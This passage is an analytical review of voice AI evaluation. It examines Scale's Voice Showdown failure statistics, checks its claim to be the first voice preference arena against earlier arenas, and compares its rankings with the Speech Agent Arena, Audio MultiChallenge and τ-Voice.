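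Qwen's profile suggests that it mainly needs a better voice. The technical post's summary attributes its failures "almost entirely" to speech generation, although the body says "primarily". *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), which gave Qwen a different voice, casts some doubt on this. In the study, 776 native English speakers in the United States each talked to one of seven models for up to ten minutes and rated it from 1 to 6. Qwen 3 Omni and Gemini 2.5 Flash spoke through the same OpenAI speech synthesiser. Qwen averaged 4.21 for overall satisfaction, compared with 4.66 for Gemini and 4.98 for GPT-4o Audio, which used its own voice.

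Among people dissatisfied with Qwen, 27% complained that it talked too much, compared with 17% for all seven models. Qwen also did badly at tasks such as booking flights. Such tasks made up 40% of the conversations in that study and are probably much rarer on ChatLab. Replacing Qwen's voice did not bring it level with the leading models.

A profile also shows why a model loses but not how often. A model could be better than its rivals in all three respects and still have evenly spread failures, so VentureBeat's conclusion that Grok has "no particular strength" doesn't follow from its even spread. Under the chess convention, and ignoring ties, the ratings imply that Grok loses about 47% of its battles and GPT Realtime 1.5 about 64%. If understanding accounts for a third of Grok's losses and 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's, users blamed mishearing in about 16% of Grok's battles and 33% of GPT Realtime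 1.5's. By that measure, Grok is considerably better at understanding speech.

The most common complaint is not necessarily the most important one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio shares first place in the baseline ranking even though users mainly faulted its speech. In the study by Gan and colleagues, a robotic or unnatural way of speaking was by far the most common complaint, but overall satisfaction correlated more strongly with ratings of answer quality (0.77) than with ratings of naturalness (0.63). People may readily mention an odd voice but care more about whether the answer helped.

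### Percentages of what?

Gosai and colleagues do not say what their percentages are shares of, and one of them is hard to explain. They report content quality as the leading failure on prompts over 40 seconds, at 31%. With three reasons and at least one tick per loss, the leading reason must account for at least a third of losses and at least a third of all ticks.

Some users may have skipped the question. If Scale still counted their losses and no reason exceeded 31%, the three reasons could cover at most 93% of losses, so at least 7% had no reason ticked. Scale may instead have counted each combination of reasons separately, so that a loss ticked for both understanding and content had its own category. That would make seven categories, and the largest could be well below a third of losses.

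The other figures also depend on how the reasons were counted. If 51% is the share of GPT Realtime 1.5's losses in which users ticked understanding, another reason could be nearly as common, because users can tick more than one. If it counts only losses where understanding was the sole reason ticked, users ticked understanding in more than 51% of losses overall.

Gan and colleagues provide the missing information for their own study. Of the 741 people who left feedback, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction. A language model sorted their complaints into 25 categories, assigning about 2.5 labels per person on average. Robotic speech therefore made up only 17% of all labels, although it came up in 43% of the 621 cases.

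Tick lists may also understate how common each reason is. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, randomly gave American adults either a list to tick or a separate yes/no question for each item. People selected items about eight percentage points more often with the yes/no questions, but the ranking of the items barely changed. Lewis and Sauro (2021), in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, found no difference when both formats appeared as grids. Scale's list has only three reasons, so people probably read all of it, but the ranking of the reasons should still be more reliable than the exact percentages.

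### Prompt length, conversation depth and noise

| Battles | Reason | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First turn | Content quality | 23% |
| Turn 11 or later | Content quality | 43% |
| Prompts under 10 seconds | Understanding (leading reason) | 38% |
| Prompts over 40 seconds | Content quality (leading reason) | 31% |

Short recordings give a model less to work with, which also makes it harder to identify the language. Gu and colleagues add that long requests are easier to understand but harder to answer well, which is plausible. However, they name both speech output and understanding as main failures on short prompts, so the 38% figure does not mean that mishearing was the dominant problem. The 31% figure for long prompts is uncertain because few prompts run past 40 seconds. If models lost 100 times on such prompts, for example, the margin of error would be about nine percentage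 points.

The share of losses blamed on content rose from 23% to 43% as conversations went on, but the answers may not have got worse. Every battle without a tie has a loser, however good both answers are. If models mishear less in later turns, perhaps because the earlier conversation helps them guess unclear words, users have to choose on other grounds. Content would then account for a larger share of losses even if the answers were as good as before.

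The people and topics also differ between early and late turns. Someone whose accent causes repeated recognition errors is unlikely to stay for eleven turns, so later turns probably overrepresent people whose speech the models recognize easily. Long conversations may also involve more demanding subjects, such as planning a trip rather than chatting about the weather. If the app switches users to the winning model after a vote, as VentureBeat reports, the mix of models will change during a conversation too. Comparing early and late battles from the same conversations would remove some of these differences.

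Gosai and colleagues also report that most models' win rates fall as conversations get longer, while those of the two GPT Realtime models rise slightly. Win rates only compare models with each other, so they can't support VentureBeat's heading for this finding, "Models degrade in conversation". If all six models got worse by the same amount, their win rates would stay the same.

One model's win is another's loss, so the average win rate over all battles is always 50%, with ties counted as half. If every model had the same number of battles and the two GPT Realtime models each gained two percentage points, the other four would have to lose one point each on average. The share of "neither" votes at each turn would be a better guide than win rates to whether the answers were getting worse.

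Background noise, echo and distance from the microphone can make speech harder to understand. Gosai and colleagues found about 12% more understanding failures in the quarter of recordings with the most noise relative to speech. They do not specify whether this means 12 percentage points, which would raise the figure from 38% to 50%, or a relative increase of 12%, which would raise it to about 43%.

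GPT Realtime 1.5 deteriorated about twice as much as the average model in these conditions, which fits its high share of understanding failures. Gosai and colleagues call the "top performing Gemini models" the most robust. But only one Gemini model competes in S2S, the only mode where users tick reasons, so that comparison probably also draws on other evidence, such as Dictate win rates.

Voice Showdown suggests that training on more varied recordings would help. That may be right, but noisy recordings could also come disproportionately from speakers of certain languages or people with cheaper phones. Adding noise to clear recordings and running them through the same models again would isolate the effect of noise.

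Only 9% of complaints in the study by Gan and colleagues involved speech recognition. The study used only native English speakers and tested neither GPT Realtime model. Voice Showdown's much higher figures therefore support Scale's argument that a test needs varied speakers, although differences in the models and in how the two projects counted complaints must explain some of the gap.

### Can users tell what went wrong?

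Users hear a model's answer but can't see how it interpreted their question, so they may misjudge why the answer was bad. Suppose someone asks which vegetables grow in partial shade, and the model misses the word "partial" and lists plants for deep shade. The user may think it recognized the whole question and gave poor advice. Conversely, a model might recognize the name "Quest Management" but lack information about the company and talk about management in general. The user might then assume it had misheard the name.

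Goetsu and Sakai (2020), in *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures*, tested how well people diagnose such problems. Thirty young Japanese adults, mostly computer science students, used a voice-operated calendar built for Amazon's Alexa. The researchers identified 586 failures in the dialogues and interviewed the participants, who mentioned 481 of them. Participants blamed speech recognition for 130 of these, or 27%. But the researchers attributed at most 42 of all 586 failures to speech recognition, so participants were wrong at least two-thirds of the time when they blamed it.

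The most common actual failure was matching a request to the wrong command. In one task, participants tried to rename an event "Christmas", but Alexa converted the word to "December 25" and the calendar did not process the request as a name change. Participants had no idea what had caused most of these failures, and ChatLab has no "I don't know" option for users in that position.

ChatLab users have more evidence about why a model failed than users in the calendar study had. The calendar gave the same apology for every failure, while a reply about risk management gives a strong hint about what the model heard. Users can also compare the two models' answers. One ChatLab user reported that GPT Realtime 1.5 mistook a Nigerian language for incoherent speech and recommended mental health assistance, while Qwen recognised the language. If one model understands a recording, the other's failure is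 unlikely to be the speaker's fault. ChatLab users' diagnoses are therefore probably better, but they may still blame mishearing too often.

Even people who study a conversation closely disagree about what went wrong. Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, had annotators sort 599 faulty chatbot messages into 17 types of error. Agreement was 0.57 between two experts and 0.49 among ten crowd workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three broad reasons should be easier to agree on than 17 narrow ones, but ChatLab users presumably don't have the manuals and examples that those annotators had.

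The boundary between content and sound is also unclear. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people's preferences between written answers agreed with preferences between the same answers read aloud only slightly more than expected by chance. An answer that seems thorough in writing may seem tedious when spoken, so a ChatLab user who reads the transcript could tick a different reason from one who only listens.

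"Sounded worse" could mean that a voice seemed less human or that it was less pleasant to talk to. Girard and colleagues compared synthetic voices with recordings of actors improvising as customer-service staff. Listeners chose the synthetic voice as the more human-sounding one in 19% of trials, but as the one they would rather talk to in 36%. A company that responded to these ticks by making its voice more human might not make people enjoy talking to it more.

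People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between two written AI answers and then explain their choice. In some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. ChatLab users may also come up with their reasons only after voting. But ChatLab doesn't swap answers, so the study doesn't show that 91% of its ticks are wrong.

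Scale cannot look up what a model heard, because an audio-native model may not transcribe the user's words. It could give the model the same question as text, but a better answer would not prove that the model had misheard the spoken version. *τ-Voice* (2026), which tests voice agents with simulated users, examined 43 failures on tasks that agents had completed in text but not in clear speech. Faulty logic was the most common cause, accounting for 13 of them. Among 48 failures under noisy conditions, faulty logic and transcription errors caused 16 each.

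## Earlier voice arenas and the claim to be the first

Scale's two launch posts word the claim differently. Gosai and colleagues call Voice Showdown "the first global preference arena for voice AI", while Gu and colleagues call it "the first preference arena for voice AI models". The second claim is broader because it omits "global". Neither post mentions an earlier voice arena, though Gosai and colleagues contrast Voice Showdown with "controlled user studies". VentureBeat attributed the claim to Scale without endorsing it.

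Whether the claim is true depends partly on what counts as voice AI. Most people would include text-to-speech programs, which read typed words aloud but don't listen to the user or compose an answer. People were already voting on these programs in 2024.

### Arenas for programs that read aloud

A developer known as mrfakename built TTS Arena with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the launch announcement, realmrfakename named Chatbot Arena as the inspiration. A visitor to TTS Arena types a line, hears two unidentified programs read it aloud, and picks the one that sounds more human. The original leaderboard has 25 entries, many with thousands of votes each (mrfakename, Srivastav and colleagues, *TTS Arena (Legacy)*, 2024).

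Artificial Analysis had a similar arena running by May 2025. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) reproduces a table from that month, with OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime in ninth place. The arena therefore ranked a conversational voice model, but only on how well the model read a script.

These arenas cannot detect a model that mishears people or gives bad advice, but they can isolate the sound of a voice better than Voice Showdown does. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes a newer Artificial Analysis leaderboard on which every program imitates the same eight voices, so a program can't win by starting with a more appealing voice. Voice Showdown, by contrast, combines all of a model's voices into one rating. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compares text-to-speech programs in Indian languages. Its listeners make a final overall choice before they are asked about six aspects of the sound, whereas ChatLab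 has a single "sounded worse" box for all of them.

Scale's claim that Voice Showdown is the first preference arena for voice AI models is wrong by about two years if text-to-speech counts. Scale presumably meant models that listen and respond, but there was an earlier arena for those too.

### Talk Arena

Researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and institutions in Singapore and Thailand built Talk Arena, the closest predecessor to Voice Showdown. They paid 484 people in the United States to try six systems. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues), which reports the work, appeared at ACL, a major language research conference, in July 2025, eight months before Scale's launch.

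Each participant recorded a question or request they would expect a voice assistant to handle, then read two anonymous answers and chose the better one or declared no preference. This is almost the same task as Dictate. Fifty people cast ten votes each on every pair of systems, for a total of 500 votes on each of the 15 pairs and 7,500 in all. Scale reports only "thousands" of comparisons across both its boards, so Talk Arena may not have been much smaller.

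Talk Arena also displayed text one character at a time, because models produce text in chunks of different sizes and a regular user might learn to recognise a model from them. Gosai and colleagues do not mention doing this for Dictate, where answers also appear as the models write them.

The winner was a pipeline in which OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the recording and Llama 3 8B, a small text model from Meta, answered the transcript. It beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took in the audio directly. Li and colleagues say this was because most requests didn't depend on tone of voice and users cared a lot about how the written answers were composed. Of 100 user explanations they read, 31% mentioned the level of detail and 24% mentioned helpfulness. They also suspect GPT-4o lost votes because its style suited spoken replies better than written ones.

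Gan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Talk Arena, later found something similar with spoken replies. People rated GPT-4o mini an average of 4.51 out of 6 when it worked in a pipeline and 3.69 when they talked to its audio-native version. The larger GPT-4o Audio scored higher than both, so pipelines don't always do better, but they are strong competitors that Voice Showdown leaves out.

Some models in Talk Arena also answered Americans in the wrong language, and 12% of the explanations mentioned whether the language was appropriate. Gu and colleagues write that existing voice benchmarks "largely miss" weaknesses of this kind. Talk Arena had revealed the problem a year earlier, though it could not measure how models treat people who speak Turkish or Hindi.

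Talk Arena and Dictate differ most in why people were speaking. Talk Arena's participants had come to test an assistant and had to think of something to ask. Li and colleagues listened to 100 of the recordings and found that half were requests for knowledge, such as "What is galaxy?", and 16% were chat, compared with 40% in Voice Showdown. The two projects defined their categories differently and had different users, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the contrast supports Scale's view that people talk differently when they are not taking part in a test. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that use would probably shift as people became familiar with the models.

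### Can benchmarks predict the votes?

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether developers could rely on existing tests instead of users' votes. They ran the models on 20 datasets covering abilities such as recognising speech, detecting sarcasm and guessing a speaker's age, then compared the scores with users' preferences.

No dataset's ranking had a correlation above 0.33 with the users' ranking. This figure is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order:

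τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With six systems there are 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.33 means that the best dataset ranked ten pairs in the same order as users did and five in the opposite order. A random ranking would match users on seven or eight pairs on average. For text models, by contrast, Li and colleagues cite several popular benchmarks whose correlations with human votes are above 0.8.

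Combining the datasets helped only a little. Li and colleagues dropped 15 that overlapped too much with the others and used the remaining five to predict which answer users would choose. Together the five explained about 30% of the variation in preferences. Only two had a clear positive relationship with the votes. One tested question answering that could be done from a transcript alone. The other tested guessing a speaker's age, and every model did worse than chance on it, so it is hard to believe users were rewarding that skill.

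This is good evidence that those 20 datasets were poor substitutes for asking people, but weaker evidence about benchmarks in general, because six systems is a very small sample. With so few, a useless benchmark would reach a tau of 0.33 or more by chance nearly one time in four, and a fairly good one could easily score that low.

Gan and colleagues got a much better result with a different set of benchmarks, chosen to cover conversation and tasks such as calling software functions. The average score across 40 tasks correlated at 0.85 with people's satisfaction after live conversations. That is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, so it isn't directly comparable with tau, and with only seven models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98. The average score also missed some differences that mattered to users. GPT-4o Audio and Qwen 3 Omni both scored 0.575, yet people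 were clearly more satisfied with GPT-4o Audio.

They then gave more weight to the test questions that best predicted satisfaction. With 100 well-chosen questions, the correlation rose to 0.98. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is inflated because each calculation included six models whose human ratings had helped set the weights.

Even if the method works as well as hoped, setting the weights requires human ratings, and so does rechecking them when models change. Human votes are therefore necessary, but perhaps not for every new model. A developer choosing between two early versions of a model might do well enough with a benchmark calibrated on earlier votes. Gu and colleagues make a stronger claim for human voting when they write of conversational prompts that "You can't score that with automated metrics."

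### Spoken answers to scripted prompts

Talk Arena compared only written answers. Two other projects from 2025 had people compare spoken ones, but with prompts that the researchers had prepared.

*S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can detect how something is said and control how they speak. In one example, a child asks how to plan a rainy day, and the model should infer from the voice that the speaker is a child. In another, the user asks for a tongue twister at three speeds. Ordinary users may seldom make such requests, so an arena built on everyday conversation could take a long time to show that a model can't handle them.

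The test has 1,243 speech samples. The researchers prepared 293 by hand, from a mix of human recordings and synthetic speech. GPT-4o wrote scripts for the other 950, and text-to-speech programs read them out. About three-quarters of these 950 are in English, and nearly all the rest are in Chinese.

Nineteen Mandarin-speaking researchers first made 432 blind comparisons using the smaller set. Judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on the same audio, matched theirs 83% of the time. Pairs of human annotators agreed 84% of the time, though only about 43 comparisons had two annotators. Jiang and colleagues then used Gemini to judge 1,001 comparisons among ten models and based the main ranking on the results.

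That ranking is therefore not a preference arena based on people's choices, although the smaller trial was. The 83% agreement may also be inflated, because the systems in the trial were far apart, with ratings from 714 to 1365, and many of the choices were probably easy.

The order at the top of the main ranking is fragile too. Qwen 2.5-Omni came first with 1246 points and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, came third with 1232. But Doubao won 68% of its comparisons to Qwen's 59%, and usually won when the two met. Jiang and colleagues updated the ratings after every comparison, and a win over an equally rated model was worth 16 points, more than the 14-point gap between first and third. Scale's Bradley-Terry ratings don't depend on the order of the comparisons.

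In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had native English speakers record scripted conversations of several turns, some with emotion or background sounds that the models were supposed to notice. Other people then compared the spoken answers blind. Removing low-quality work left 1,602 comparisons among ten models and a set of human replies.

They also had people score each answer separately against a checklist of seven to nine yes-or-no criteria. Both methods produced the same top four and bottom four models, but the order within the top four differed. GPT-4o Realtime came first on the checklists but fourth in the votes, where Step-Audio-Chat came first.

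Du and colleagues conclude that either method is reliable only when the gap between models is large, and that more comparisons do little to separate close ones. The first point is unsurprising with so few votes, because eleven competitors form 55 pairs, which leaves about 29 comparisons per pair and a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. Voice Showdown probably has far more votes per pair and can detect smaller gaps, but models tied on its leaderboards could still swap places under another scoring method.

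MTalk-Bench also gives reason to doubt AI judges. When they listened to raw audio, their rankings for non-verbal features such as background sound were almost uncorrelated with people's. They did much better with transcripts that had labels such as "[laughs]". This strengthens the case for human listeners when the sound of an answer matters. But people were also biased toward longer answers, which they chose 56.5% of the time. Scale found the same preference in S2S.

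### How much of the claim holds

| Arena | Who speaks | Prompts | What voters compare | Languages | Who votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTS Arena | Nobody | Voter's own, typed | Two readings of the same text | Not stated | Anyone online |
| Talk Arena | The voter | Voter's own, one at a time | Two written answers | Mostly English | 484 paid people in the US |
| S2S-Arena | Mostly synthetic voices | Scripted | Two spoken answers | English and Chinese | 19 researchers, then an AI model |
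| MTalk-Bench | Paid native English speakers | Scripted conversations | Two spoken answers | English | People recruited online |
| Voice Showdown | The voter | Voter's own, from ongoing conversations | Two written or two spoken answers | More than 60 | ChatLab users |

Talk Arena already had blind votes, people's own spoken prompts and a ranking of audio models. The broad claim by Gu and colleagues to be first is therefore false, even if "voice AI models" means only models that take spoken input.

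The narrower claim by Gosai and colleagues is easier to defend. Talk Arena recruited only in the United States, and neither S2S-Arena nor MTalk-Bench came close to Scale's range of speakers. TTS Arena was open to the whole internet, so it might count as global, but its models did not take speech as input. Among these arenas, Voice Showdown is the first global one for models that do. Artificial Analysis' arena of live calls came five months later, so it does not affect the claim.

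Gu and colleagues also claim that no earlier voice benchmark relied solely on "real human speech from a global user base". Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers around the world, was already in use as a benchmark, and Li and colleagues took some of their tests from it. But its volunteers mostly read prepared sentences aloud, so the claim is reasonable if "user base" means people talking to an assistant for their own purposes.

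People had already compared spoken answers in S2S-Arena and MTalk-Bench. But none of the earlier projects let people compare spoken answers to something they had just said themselves, placed the comparison inside a conversation they were already having, or collected votes in dozens of languages. Voice Showdown was the first to do these things, unless a lesser-known arena did them earlier, and they matter more to the value of its results than the broader claim to be first.

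## Live calls, completed tasks and later rankings

In a Voice Showdown battle, the user speaks, stops and then compares two answers. A model that tends to interrupt people can't do so, because the user has already finished speaking. Both answers start at the same time, which hides slow replies. A user who asks a model to book a table votes on the answer, whether or not the table is booked.

### Scale's full-duplex plan

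Scale intended to add a full-duplex mode to deal with interruptions and overlapping speech. When Showdown launched, Gu and colleagues wrote that the mode was "coming to Showdown next", and VentureBeat described it as in development. Scale's technical post, published the same day, called it a plan. By early December, there was no sign that the mode had launched.

The comparison method may be part of the difficulty. In that post, Gosai and colleagues write that interruptions and overlapping speech "cannot be reduced to side-by-side preference judgments", so Scale needs another way to rank models. They don't explain why, but one problem is that a battle gives two models the same recording, whereas in a live conversation what the user says next depends on what the model does. If one model interrupts after "I'd like a table for" and the other waits, the user will say different things to them,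 and the two models will no longer be answering the same prompt.

Models can still be compared in pairs if people judge whole calls instead of single answers. Each person holds a separate conversation with each model and says which they preferred. The conversations will differ, but over many calls the differences should mostly average out.

Gu and colleagues also wrote that existing full-duplex benchmarks relied on scripted scenarios and automated metrics, and that none used human preference. The claim about scripted scenarios soon needed qualifying, because *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on recordings of real people hesitating and correcting themselves. GPT Realtime did best, completing 60% of the tasks on the first attempt. But the benchmark still measured accuracy, delay and turn-taking rather than human preference. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a later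 full-duplex benchmark set in six simulated worlds, used no real human speech.

### Two calls to a dentist

The second part of the claim held until 24 August 2026, when Artificial Analysis opened its arena of live calls. According to its *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), the participants are paid and screened. Each receives a scenario, calls two anonymous models separately and picks the call they preferred, with no option to declare a tie. In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the model must use tools, which are software functions for looking something up or changing a record. The other 20 need only conversation, such as asking about a swimming pool's Sunday hours.

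Artificial Analysis has published one scenario in full. The participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient who wants a dental check-up on Tuesday at 9:30am. She gives her member number so the receptionist can find her registration. If 9:30 is taken, she should book the earliest available morning, and she should ask the receptionist to read back the day and time.

The model plays Alex, the receptionist. Its instructions are to keep replies short and never guess a fact that a tool can provide. Alex has to fetch Joanne's record, check which appointments are free and call the "book_slot" function with the right time and name. The participant then makes the same call to the second model. In the demonstration recordings, the call took 2 minutes 12 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 3 minutes 10 seconds with Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0.

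For scenarios with tools, an AI judge also assesses whether the model completed the task. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the judge first discards calls in which the participant abandoned the scenario or the record is too unclear to assess. It then compares the model's tool calls with the caller's final request. For example, a model fails if it books the wrong morning or says "You're all set" without booking anything. It doesn't fail for forgetting to read the time back, though the caller may think less of the model for it.

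### Pleasant calls and completed ones

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* listed 21 entries in September. Its sample counts imply about 7,200 comparisons. These are some of the results:

| Model | Preference rating | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 1046 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High | 1014 | 71.8% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 (anchor) | 1000 | 85.1% |
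| GPT Realtime | 944 | 89.4% |
| ElevenLabs Agents (a pipeline) | 937 | 90.5% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 High | 908 | 94.7% |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 699 | 77.8% |

"Minimal" and "High" refer to how much a model reasons before it speaks. The 138-point gap between the first Gemini entry and Grok means callers would prefer Gemini about 69% of the time. But Gemini failed a quarter of its tasks, while Grok failed about 5%.

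One reason is that callers often can't tell whether the model completed the task. Artificial Analysis notes that in some calls the model sounds as though it has done what the caller asked, even though the final tool call failed. Participants choose right after hanging up, and they never experience the consequences of a failure, such as arriving at a clinic without an appointment. Telling callers the outcome before they choose would show how much they care about it.

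Preference and task success are only weakly correlated, at about 0.28 across all 21 entries and 0.19 without one Qwen model that completed only 29% of its tasks. Some divergence is expected because the preference rating also covers the 20 scenarios with no task to complete. Artificial Analysis calculates a separate rating for scenarios with tools, which would make a fairer comparison.

This matters a great deal to a company choosing a model to take bookings, but little to someone who wants a model for chitchat, the largest category of prompts in Voice Showdown. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation*, a guide for developers, recommends measuring audio quality and content separately, because natural speech cannot make up for a task done wrongly.

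Callers also tended to prefer faster models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal took 0.96 seconds to start speaking, GPT-Realtime-2 High took 1.14 and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus took 1.54, and their ratings fall in that order. There are large exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High, which came second despite a delay of almost three seconds. Artificial Analysis measures these delays on spoken reasoning puzzles, and a model may answer a question about appointments much sooner. The pattern suggests that Voice Showdown leaves out something people care about when it equalises delay, but it doesn't show how much it matters to them.

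Artificial Analysis also runs an automated test of how models handle pauses, interruptions and murmurs such as "mm-hmm". Its late-November rankings, published in Chinese as *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, include the scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal, the callers' favourite, scored 72%, while Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, which had the lowest preference rating, scored 98%. An automated test of turn-taking apparently can't replace asking callers, which supports Scale's view that evaluating full-duplex conversation needs human judgment too.

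### Why GPT Realtime 1.5 does better on the telephone

OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 ranks below its predecessor, GPT Realtime, in Voice Showdown but above it in the Speech Agent Arena.

| | GPT Realtime | GPT Realtime 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice Showdown S2S rating, March | 962 | 920 |
| Speech Agent Arena preference, September | 944 | 1000 |
| Speech Agent Arena preference, late November | 967 | 1000 |
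| Speech Agent Arena tasks completed | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| Seconds before speaking | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The 56-point gap in September had a margin of error of 27 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of that size implies that callers would prefer the newer model about 58% of the time. By late November the gap had shrunk to 33 points, which implies a preference rate of about 55%. Scale counts ties as half a win and Artificial Analysis doesn't allow them, so only the direction of the gap is comparable between the two arenas.

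Language seems the most likely explanation. More than a third of Voice Showdown's battles are not in English, and GPT Realtime 1.5 answered about a fifth of non-English prompts in English. The Speech Agent Arena's published scenarios are in English, and Artificial Analysis mentions no other languages.

Voice Showdown's ratings imply that GPT Realtime 1.5 wins about 44% of its battles against GPT Realtime overall under the chess convention. If it also won 58% of the English battles there, it would have to win only 18% of the non-English ones for the total to be that low. That would be a very large drop, but it could happen with a model that often replies in the wrong language.

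The reported head-to-head result, about one win in four, is harder to explain. If GPT Realtime 1.5 won 58% of the English battles and lost all the battles in other languages, it would still win 38% overall. Language could therefore explain the result only if this pair's battles had a very unusual mix of languages.

GPT Realtime 1.5 does worst in Voice Showdown on short, noisy recordings. If short prompts were the whole problem, the model should also have struggled on the telephone, where short turns are common. "Tuesday at nine thirty", for example, takes about two seconds to say, less than Scale's minimum for a battle. Noise may matter more, since paid participants have reason to find a quiet room. A caller can also repeat a misheard word, whereas in Voice Showdown one mishearing can lose the battle.

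The assigned tasks could help the newer model too. A model set up as a dental receptionist can predict roughly what callers will say, which makes their speech easier to recognise. But callers can't have preferred GPT Realtime 1.5 for completing more tasks, because it completed slightly fewer, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

In the live format, GPT Realtime 1.5 starts speaking about a sixth of a second sooner, an advantage that Voice Showdown removes. That head start seems too small to reverse a ranking by itself, but the newer model may also handle pauses and interruptions in ways that callers like.

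Scale could use its existing votes to narrow down the cause by publishing how these two models compare in English battles with clear recordings. If GPT Realtime 1.5 won those, language and noise would explain most of the reversal. If it lost, the cause would have to include the tasks, the live format or the voters. Artificial Analysis could then have its participants call both models in English about anything they liked. If GPT Realtime 1.5 fell behind without an assigned task, the tasks would be the likely cause. If it stayed ahead, the live format would be a stronger candidate, and repeating the calls with equal delays would show whether speed was responsible.

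### Audio MultiChallenge

Scale's own benchmark of spoken dialogue also puts GPT Realtime 1.5 ahead. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, collected 452 English conversations from 47 speakers, who talked without a script and left in their hesitations and background noise. The conversations last three to eight turns and test four abilities:

- remembering details from earlier turns, including sounds such as heavy rain that should affect advice on what to wear
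- continuing to follow instructions
- staying consistent when the user questions a correct answer
- handling corrections, as when someone orders four of something and then changes it to six

Every model receives the same conversation history and produces only the last answer, so an early mistake can't send the conversation in a different direction. Another AI model checks the text of that answer against a list of requirements written by people. The tested model passes only if its answer meets all of them. Its voice doesn't affect the score.

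On Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard in April 2026, GPT Realtime 1.5 had a pass rate of 34.7% when it answered in speech, compared with 20.4% for GPT Realtime, each with a margin of error of about four points. GPT-4o Audio passed 23.2%, although it leads GPT Realtime 1.5 by 139 points in Voice Showdown. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o Audio because contributors found difficult cases by talking to either GPT-4o Audio or Gemini 2.5 Pro until it failed, so the test includes many conversations chosen because GPT-4o Audio had got them wrong.

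GPT Realtime 1.5 beat its predecessor here without any live conversation, which makes the live format a less convincing explanation for the reversal. This isn't conclusive, because giving a correct answer is different from giving one people prefer. Prompt length also remains a possible explanation, since the recordings average roughly 24 seconds per turn, about twice the median prompt in Voice Showdown.

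The two Scale tests' rankings are more similar for written answers. Gemini 3 Pro leads Dictate and has the highest score on Audio MultiChallenge, 54.7%, while Phi-4 Multimodal is at or near the bottom of both.

Spoken answers have since improved. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-Realtime-2 passed 48.5% of conversations at its highest reasoning setting, which put it first among models that answer in speech.

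### τ-Voice

Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for businesses,tests whether a voice model can resolve a customer's problem. Sierra's *τ-Voice* has 278 tasks involving shops, airlines and telephone companies, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. The caller is a language model with a synthetic voice. The software passes audio between the caller and the model in 200-millisecond slices, so both can talk at once. A model completes a task if the company's database ends up in the right state.

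The tasks come from an existing text benchmark, so Sierra could directly compare voice with text. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. In the original test, three voice models completed 31–51% when the caller had an American accent and a quiet line. Adding other accents, noise and interruptions lowered this to 26–38%.

The models also failed in different ways in those harder conditions. Grok spoke before the caller had finished about 84 times per hundred turns. GPT Realtime 1.5 interrupted much less, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and asides that it should have talked through. Gemini was slow to interrupt but often failed to respond at all. Voice Showdown could not have detected these problems, except perhaps Gemini's failure to respond.

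QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), the abstract of a talk that Sierra's Soham Ray is due to give in mid-December, attributes 94.8% of agent failures to general conversational skills rather than knowledge of a particular business. These skills include taking turns and repairing misunderstandings. If that is right, turn-based battles don't test several of the skills that most often decide whether a voice agent succeeds.

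Sierra's test is limited to English, and its caller has a perfect memory and more patience than most people. Synthetic speech may also inflate the models' scores. On Audio MultiChallenge, most models did better when Scale Labs replaced the human recordings with synthetic ones.

Sierra's post on *τ-Voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Artificial Analysis ran the same test on that Grok model and got 52%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Sierra keeps its official caller voices private, so Artificial Analysis may have used different ones, which could explain part of the gap.

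The model Phonic 1 has the highest score, 79.9%, in Artificial Analysis' late-November table. The score column is labeled τ-Voice 2.0, a newer version of the test whose scores are not comparable with the first version's. But GPT-Realtime-2 High is listed at 39.8%, exactly its score on the first version, so the column apparently mixes scores from both versions. The newest models have clearly improved, but subtracting an old score from a new one could be misleading.

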